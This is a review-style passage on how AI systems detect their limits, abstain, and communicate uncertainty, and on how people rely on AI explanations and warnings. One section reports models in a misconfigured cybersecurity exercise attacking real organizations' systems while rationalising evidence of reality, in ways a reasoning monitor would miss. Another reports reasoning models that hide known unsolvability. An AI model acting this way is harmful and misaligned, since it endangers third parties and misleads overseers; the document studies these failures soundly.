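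Range checks miss strange combinations of ordinary values. The invented apartment in the experiments described earlier had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and neither number is unusual by itself. Out-of-distribution detection methods look for inputs unlike the training data. A simple method measures how far an input is from the training examples, taking into account which values normally occur together. For images, the software can measure this distance using a neural network's internal features instead of raw pixels. Other methods train a separate model to estimate how probable an input is.

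The developers then choose a threshold, for example one that flags 5 percent of ordinary inputs. A stricter threshold catches more strange inputs but causes more false alarms. No threshold helps if the measure is poor. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and others studied models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image is. They found that the models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data.

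Detection also can't make up for missing information. A student who has never borrowed can have the same three inputs, all within range, as a careful borrower on a low income. No detector can tell them apart unless the lender also records how long each applicant has been borrowing.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to turn a model's uncertain outputs into sets of possible answers with a guaranteed maximum error rate. For example, a lender whose model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay might want the set to contain the true outcome at least 90 percent of the time.

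1. The lender takes 99 past applicants whose outcomes it knows and whom the developers didn't use for training.
2. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A large number means the model was badly surprised.
3. It sorts the numbers and takes the 90th smallest, because 90 percent of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose this is 0.7.
4. For a new applicant, it lists every outcome with a surprise of 0.7 or less, which means every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

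If the model gives an applicant an 80 percent chance of repaying, the list contains only "repay". If the chance is 60 percent, the list contains both "repay" and "default", and the lender can pass the case to an officer. The method's main advantage is that the guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

But the guarantee is an average over all applicants, including those whose lists contain both outcomes and so can't be wrong. If half of all applicants get both, all the errors are in the other half, and as many as 20 percent of the single answers could be wrong.

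Conformal prediction also assumes that the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 past ones. A lender's data can easily violate this assumption, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An applicant with an income of 400 also violates it. The method therefore handles the blurred bird much better than the apple, and a lender would still need the range check. In a 2024 paper cited in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and others adapted the method to decide when language models should abstain.

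### Fewer errors and fewer answers

Any system can reduce its errors by answering fewer cases, so an error rate means little without the coverage, the share of cases the system answers. For example, a lender's system that decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong has an error rate of 10%, however many other applications it left undecided.

| Cases withheld | Cases answered | Errors among the answers | Error rate |
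|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 200 chosen at random | 800 | about 80 | 10% |
| 200 that include 70 of the errors | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |

The improvement in the last row comes from a confidence measure that ranks wrong decisions below most of the right ones. Withholding cases at random would bring no improvement. Even when cases are withheld by confidence, the system would have decided 130 of the 200 withheld cases correctly.

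With Chow's penalties of 1 for each error and c for each withheld answer, answering everything gives a total of 100, and withholding the 200 cases gives 30 + 200c. Withholding is therefore worthwhile if c is below 0.35, which is also the share of errors among the withheld cases (70 out of 200).

The 3.75 percent error rate covers only the system's own answers. If the loan officers get 70 of the 200 withheld cases wrong, the lender makes 100 mistakes in total, the same as before, and has also paid for the reviews.

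### Eye-screening software that can decline to answer

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It advises either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, without a doctor interpreting the photographs. If the photographs aren't good enough, it reports that instead, and the operator can take new ones, using eye drops to widen the pupils if necessary.

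Michael Abràmoff and others tested the software on 900 people at 10 primary care sites. Experts could grade the photographs of 852 of them, and the software gave a result for 819 of those (96.1 percent). It detected 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy (87.4 percent) and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (89.5 percent).

These accuracy figures leave out the 33 people for whom the software gave no result. In the worst case, if all 33 had the disease and their clinics sent them home, the detection rate would fall to 173 out of 231, or about 75 percent. A clinic therefore needs a plan for people whose photographs the software can't grade.

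The FDA also specified in advance that clinics shouldn't use the software on some patients, such as people with persistent vision loss or those who have had laser treatment on the retina. The agency warned against using it during pregnancy, when retinopathy can progress quickly. Although the software can detect a blurred photograph, it can't detect pregnancy, so staff have to check.

A system can abstain much more often outside a trial. Emma Beede and others studied a different retinopathy system, developed by Google, in clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21 percent of the first 1,838 images, partly because nurses had to take photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough. A strict quality threshold protects patients from wrong results, but patients without a result may have to travel to a specialist unnecessarily.

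### The operational design domain of automated vehicles

SAE International, an engineering organization, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions an automated driving system is designed to handle. These can include types of road, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. The domain is like the income range of 15 to 150, but it has many more dimensions, and some are hard to measure. For example, a limit of "no heavy rain" is useful only if the car can measure how heavy the rain is.

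A loan system can abstain by doing nothing, but a car on a motorway still needs to be controlled. SAE's levels of automation differ partly in who takes over when the car leaves the conditions its system was designed for. At level 3, the system asks a person in the car to drive. At level 4, it must be able to bring the car to a safe state by itself. A level 5 system would be able to drive wherever and whenever a typical human driver could.

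United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, details how a level 3 system must flag its limits and then abstain from driving. In its original form, the regulation allowed the system to drive at up to 60 kilometers per hour, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the car approaches the limits of its domain, the system has to ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must wait at least 10 seconds before slowing the car to a stop with the hazard lights on.

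Stopping also has drawbacks. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars came to many dark traffic lights. Waymo later said that its cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. It said so many requests arrived together that the delays added to congestion. Unusual conditions often affect many cases at once, so a company that plans for the average number of cases its system refers to staff may have too few people during such an event.

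### What designed conditions mean for a language model

Nobody can write down a range of acceptable inputs for a general-purpose language model, because its developers intend it to accept almost any text. A lender that uses one to answer customers' questions can, for example, limit it to questions about the lender's own loans, so a question about chest pain is clearly out of scope. Without such limits, it is easier to list the kinds of question the model shouldn't answer outright than the inputs it can handle.

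Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, identify six kinds.

| Kind of question | Example about loans |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What will interest rates be in 2060? |
| The question contains a false premise | Why does the law forbid loans to students? |
| The answer may have changed since training | What is the bank's interest rate today? |
| The answer is a matter of opinion | Is it wrong to charge interest? |
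| The context lacks necessary facts | I earn 45. What is my score? |
| The user's intention is unclear | Is it enough? |

Of these, only the question about today's interest rate is much like an income of 400, because its answer lies outside the model's training data. In the others, the difficulty is in the question itself, and a better model would identify it rather than overcome it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore define abstention broadly, to include pointing out a false premise, answering part of the question or expressing uncertainty, as well as replying "I don't know".

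### Why training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The paper attributes such confident errors to the two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that its rate of false statements must be at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. These results apply only to models that imitate the text well, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no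 errors.

Later training should teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and the expected score from answering is

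p − 3 × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is above 0.75. It is Chow's rule again, with t equal to 1 − c.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made the same case in Nature, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The reasoning about incentives is sound, but it explains models' behavior only to the extent that developers train them to do well on such tests. A model could also guess because it overestimates its chance of being right, and a better scoring rule alone wouldn't correct that.

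OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. That is true in principle, but it does not establish whether models can detect when they should abstain.

### How often language models abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer outright. They made some of these by deleting necessary facts from mathematics and science problems. The models' success at withholding an outright answer ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones.

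Training models to reason made matters worse. When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24 percent less often on average than the models they were built from, and they often invented the missing facts. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models registered internally whether a problem was solvable but failed to report this in their answers. If so, the problem is partly unfaithful reporting rather than missing knowledge.

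The benchmark used a small language model to classify each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels only 88 percent of the time. The benchmark also covers models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1. Instructions that described when to abstain improved the results considerably, so a lender with a good prompt may get better results than a model's default behavior suggests.

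More recent results show that models differ widely in how they balance answering and abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) in the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answered 79 percent of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it answered about 12 percent incorrectly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9 percent. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to more than half (12 of 21 percentage points). Gemini 4 Carbon did so for only 4 percent, the lowest share of any model.

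That figure alone isn't enough to tell which model is better. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8 percent, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The right balance between answering and abstaining depends on how much harm errors do. The net score deducts one point per mistake, so answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, each mistake would lose 9 points, and the same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would earn 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 points per 100 questions, compared with zero for declining them all. The model might abstain more if told about the heavier penalty.

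### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In a 2026 case study by Kalai and others, which Moon cites, four leading models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, all four scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

Moon then studied 12 versions of small open models to find out whether abstaining more means following the rule. At a threshold of 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 percent. The models were responding to the wording, not to the threshold, which measuring abstention alone would not have shown. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen.

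Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold, so misjudging their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, though, and the leading models in the earlier case study did respond in the right direction. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026) found that models' willingness to answer depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for mistakes.

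A lender could apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected these figures using questions with known answers, and withheld answers that fell below the threshold. This external rule beat the models' own "I abstain" decisions at a threshold of 50 percent. But a confidence measure can also fail outside the conditions it was designed for. When Moon based the correction on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the rule did worse than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 75 percent.

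The same problem arises between languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) warns that if a model's confidence does not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones in African languages, speakers of those languages will receive confidently wrong answers. It recommends measuring confidence in each setting before using it to decide when a model should defer to someone else. A lender that had tested its chatbot only in English would not know whether its confidence threshold protected customers who wrote in Yoruba.

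### When a model explains away the evidence

Systems can also fail to signal that they have passed a limit, even when they have plenty of evidence that they have. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models in cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The models gained access to real organizations' systems, and in most cases continued despite strong signs that their environment was real.

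For one of these runs, Anthropic showed each piece of output on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such a sign in only about 1 percent of its steps. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because only the copies had to answer a direct question. But in 72 percent of its steps, the model described what it saw as part of the simulation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found that the model acknowledged possible harm less readily after it had committed to a plan.

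A higher confidence threshold wouldn't have helped, because the model's stated confidence was itself wrong. Its explanations were also unreliable. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but later wrote that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models said about themselves. One of its automated monitors, which checks models' written reasoning for signs of reckless behavior, would have missed the incident for the same reason.

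Stronger evidence changed what the model said more than what it did. For the most part, the model stopped only when the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was real. Newer models reasoned with less bias and took harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the incident, but they still took them in about 30 percent of runs.

Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated from the internet. Like the lender's range check, isolation does not depend on the system's own judgment about whether it is within its limits.

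### Testing for limits since 2021

When NIST published its principles, Phillips and colleagues knew of only "limited work" on developing and evaluating systems' knowledge limits, and they left the subject out of their review of tests. They underrated research that used other names for the subject. Chow's rule was half a century old, and Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv had applied the same idea to neural networks in 2017.

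Auditors had also begun to cover the subject. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a translation of an assessment catalog published in German in July 2021, two months before the NIST report. It calls for a description of a system's intended application context and has separate chapters on intercepting errors and estimating uncertainty.

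Researchers can now measure how often language models abstain, whether they abstain on the right questions and whether they respond to a stated threshold. These tests mostly use questions already labelled as answerable or not. It is harder to test whether a system will notice conditions that its developers didn't foresee. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added one and expects other gaps remain. A lender has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It can easily test its range check with an income of 400, but it will discover the problem with students only if somebody thinks of an applicant who has never borrowed.

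## What people do with explanations and warnings

A lender's range check can flag an income of 400, but the loan still goes through if the loan officer ignores the flag. The NIST report's introduction says such signals should increase confidence in explanations. More confidence helps only if it is justified, so the criteria also need to be tested by their effect on people's decisions.

### Trust and reliance

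Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people. Reliance is the behavior of following a system's advice. The two can differ, as when an officer distrusts the loan score but follows it anyway because overriding it means extra paperwork.

Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right.

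| | Officer follows the score | Officer overrides the score |
|---|---|---|
| The score is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The score is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and criticizes it for depending on luck. Suppose two applicants have identical figures and both score high enough for approval, but only one repays. By the table, the officer was right to follow the score in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two applicants apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people follow the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right.

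People can also rely on an AI well and still make poor decisions. In another of their examples, an AI that labels images is right 10 percent of the time, and its explanations let people recognize every right answer. Two people, Avery and Blake, both rely on it almost perfectly. Avery, who is right 80 percent of the time alone, would reach 82 percent with the AI's help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), while Blake, who is right 50 percent of the time alone, would reach only 55 percent.

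### When agreement looks like better judgment

An explanation can improve people's accuracy without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose a loan officer follows 80 percent of a system's right recommendations and 50 percent of its wrong ones, and explanations raise these figures to 90 and 60 percent. The officer now follows more of both kinds of recommendation, by the same 10 points. Out of 100 cases, the officer's correct decisions rise from 74 to 80 if the system is right in 80, but stay at 65 if it is right in only 50.

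Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suspected that earlier studies had overstated the benefit of explanations because the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one test on deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time, so the participants would have done better to copy its answers.

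Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

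On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, their accuracy rose to 89 percent, higher than that of people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, it was 88 percent. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's confidence in any of the three tasks.

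The averages hid opposite effects for the beer reviews and logic questions, where explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, which may have taught them to be wary of it.

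People still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the highest-quality explanations, which a researcher had selected by hand, found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. The first group was not significantly more accurate.

### Newer experiments

Explanations from language models seem to have effects similar to those of highlighted words, though they can be longer and more persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with explanations. Much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

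In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence rose, although the explanation had not made them more accurate. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time in the past, so many were probably relying on it too little, and the explanations didn't correct that.

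*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favorable result, with explanations increasing appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice into parts. But their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If the AI was usually right, the whole gain could have come from people agreeing with it more often, whether or not its advice was right, as it did for the loan officer with the more accurate system.

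### What the pooled experiments show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against people alone, and against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers.

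Both reviews measure differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means one group did better by about half a standard deviation.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
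| Effect of explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

The second row means that, on average, someone who knew in advance whether the person or the AI was better at the task would have gotten better results by letting that one do it alone. It does not show that AI advice made people perform worse.

The 2026 review's result for explanations (p = 0.002) is the best recent evidence in their favor, but it is weak evidence that explanations caused the gains. Experiments that included explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these comparisons as exploratory. They also measured the benefit against people working alone, a baseline people can beat just by agreeing more with a strong AI. Still, there might be a real difference between the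 two generations of systems, because a language model's explanation often includes facts or steps that a reader can check, while a list of important features usually does not.

The 2024 review suggests that people's own skill matters more than the explanation. It describes experiments by Ángel Cabrera and others in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on two different tasks. When judging fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI's advice on it.

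People might also need practice to benefit from explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. They again compared people with AI against the better of the two alone. With explanations but no such feedback, g was −0.31. With both, it was +0.30, but the plausible range ran from −0.18 to +0.48, so the combination may have had no benefit.

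No study in the review compared the same task with and without feedback, so the difference could have another cause. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their explanations still didn't help. Feedback is also impractical for lenders, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

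Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets someone verify the AI's answer. They say most explanations fail to improve decisions because they describe how the AI decided instead.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way out, and a person has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI highlights a path, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it passes through a wall. Helena Vasconcelos and others used similar mazes in experiments where explanations did reduce overreliance.

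Even this explanation has limits. If the highlighted path goes through a wall, the AI's reasoning is faulty, but there could still be another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one doesn't help much, because the person also needs to see the paths to the other two.

Highlighting a passage can help people check an AI's answer in one task and be useless in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, those words may have determined its answer, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the reviewer liked the film.

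To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, they judge that the explanation let people check the answer, and people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21, neither was true. In the other three, people with the AI did better than either alone, but they also did so when they saw only its recommendation and confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. At least one of the five successes, a trivia quiz, is also debatable, because Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies in which the AI would have done better alone.

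Some explanations also help by revealing that the AI has made an obvious mistake. If a system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this seldom works, because an AI can have a believable reason for a wrong answer, and people may reject a correct answer when they notice that the AI's reason for it is bad.

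Fok and Weld's argument challenges NIST's third principle, because an explanation can be unfaithful and still let people check an answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 would still let anyone confirm the answer. They conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether people can use it to check the answer, but they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn an AI's abilities over time.

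In lending, whether an explanation can help depends on who is using it. No explanation lets a loan officer verify that an applicant will repay, because that depends on the future. A study of lending decisions is among the 21 failures on Fok and Weld's list. But a refused applicant wants to check whether the lender treated them correctly, and for that they need the lender's real reasons.

### What people think a language model knows

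Warnings are supposed to help by telling people when to be careful. For language models, the warning can be part of the answer's wording.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well language models convey their uncertainty to users. They took answers from three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible responses. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers and explanations, but not the confidence figures, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

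The researchers found two gaps, one of which is the calibration gap. It is the difference between how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence in the model matches that accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

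| Model | Model's own confidence | People's confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o version | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their ordinary explanations didn't convey. These models are old, and newer ones may word their answers differently, but the comparison doesn't depend on how capable a model is.

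In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with answers that had only a phrase such as "I am not sure", and the evidence favored no real difference between the two. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations typically had 115 words and the short answers 9. A lender that lengthens its refusal letters could make applicants more certain that the refusals are right without helping them judge whether they are.

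Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence, using only the cases from the same data in which the wording happened to match. Both gaps narrowed, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right only 33 percent of the time, while the model's was right 39 percent of the time.

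A warning can show people that an answer is doubtful without giving them a better one. It is more useful to someone who can find the right answer another way, such as a loan officer who can phone an applicant's employer.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

People respond strongly to how certain an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

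| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4 percent, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the difference between the first phrase and the last is not. People relied on "I would answer it's" about as much as on "fairly sure", even though it expresses no particular confidence, so a model can encourage reliance just by leaving out its doubts.

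Relying less on an AI is an improvement only if most of the answers people reject are wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the search engine's responses began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants were less confident in it and agreed with it less often, and their answers were more accurate. This result is better than the one in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, perhaps because these participants could follow links to sources.

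Other warnings have drawbacks. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. The loan officer, reacting the same way, would make fewer bad loans but turn away more good applicants.

In a much larger experiment of their own, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answer versions were wrong. For example, one wrong version advised watering the plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight. Some participants also saw a confidence label (high or low), a confidence percentage (85 or 30) or icons for sources, while others saw only the answer.

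People were poor at spotting the errors, rating correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. The format of the indicator changed their ratings only slightly, and it made no difference to their trust once they had learned whether the answer was right. These comparisons combined high- and low-confidence versions of each format, so they don't show that a low-confidence label is useless. The experiment measured people's impressions of the answers, not whether they acted on them.

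Interviews with eight users suggest that one reason such labels can fail is that people can misunderstand what a confidence figure measures, even when it is well calibrated. Some took "85% confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so there was no need to verify anything.

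### Warnings that people learn to ignore

Warnings also become less effective if most of the cases they flag turn out to be fine. Suppose a lender gets 10,000 applications, and 10 of them fall outside the conditions its score was designed for. A detector that catches all 10 but also flags 5 percent of ordinary applications will produce about 510 warnings, and 98 percent of them will be false alarms. An officer who checks dozens of warnings without finding a problem has good reason to pay less attention to the next one.

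In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and others found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. In a 2017 study of reminders in medical records, Jessica Ancker and others found that clinicians became less likely to accept a reminder as they received more of them during a patient's visit. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring one isn't always a mistake. But people who have learned to dismiss irrelevant warnings may also dismiss an important one.

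This complicates the case for flagging unusual applications instead of withholding a score. An officer can dismiss a flag with a click, but if there is no score, the officer has to make a decision. But withholding scores would also make about 500 ordinary applicants wait for a manual review.

### Explanations and warnings together

A system that followed NIST's second, third and fourth principles would give people a clear and faithful explanation and signal when it had reached its limits. A few experiments come close to testing this combination.

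Bansal and colleagues tested "adaptive explanations". When the AI's confidence in its judgment of a review was below about 89 percent, it highlighted the best evidence for the other answer as well as its own. People agreed with the AI less often in these uncertain cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve, because they still had to get the answer right themselves. The experiment also dealt only with low confidence, so it didn't address cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

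The apartment experiments were closer to the apple example, because people who saw the price formula were no longer at a disadvantage when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual layout. But the researchers wrote that message for an apartment they already knew to be misleading. A detector in real use would have to find such cases itself and would raise false alarms.

Berger and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and others, which found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance with it in a control task. None of these experiments paired an explanation with an automatic out-of-scope warning, so they don't show whether people would heed the warning or trust a convincing explanation instead.

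### From a faithful explanation to a better decision

The case for NIST's criteria depends on two claims, that faithful explanations help people understand a system and that this understanding helps them make better decisions. Researchers have tested these claims very unevenly.

Baer and colleagues directly varied how correct an explanation was and measured how well people predicted the AI's output. Earlier studies had compared existing explanation methods. Baer and colleagues describe one, by Julien Colin and others, that found no clear relation between a method's faithfulness scores and how well its explanations helped people predict a model's output. For some sets of images, the methods with better scores seemed to help people less. Because the methods also differed in complexity and appearance, this is not good evidence that faithfulness makes explanations less helpful.

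The link from understanding to decisions is the least tested. Most experiments on reliance give people an explanation and measure their decisions, but not what they understood. When explanations fail in such an experiment, it is hard to tell whether people misunderstood them or understood them and still decided badly. The apartment experiments measured both understanding and decisions, and the people who could best predict the model were sometimes worse at correcting it. Mangold and colleagues found that user studies tend to concentrate on particular measures instead of evaluating a system as a whole, which helps explain why so few follow an explanation's effect through understanding to decisions.

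Many researchers have directly tested whether explanations improve decisions. On average, adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation and confidence improves decisions little, except perhaps where people can use the explanation to check the answer. Wording that expresses doubt reliably changes how much people rely on an answer, but improves their decisions only in some experiments.

Almost all of this evidence concerns people in the loan officer's position, who have to decide whether to take an AI's advice. The refused applicant has to decide whether to accept the refusal, dispute it, or change something and apply again. An explanation that doesn't make the officer more accurate could still show the applicant that the bank had recorded an on-time payment as missed.
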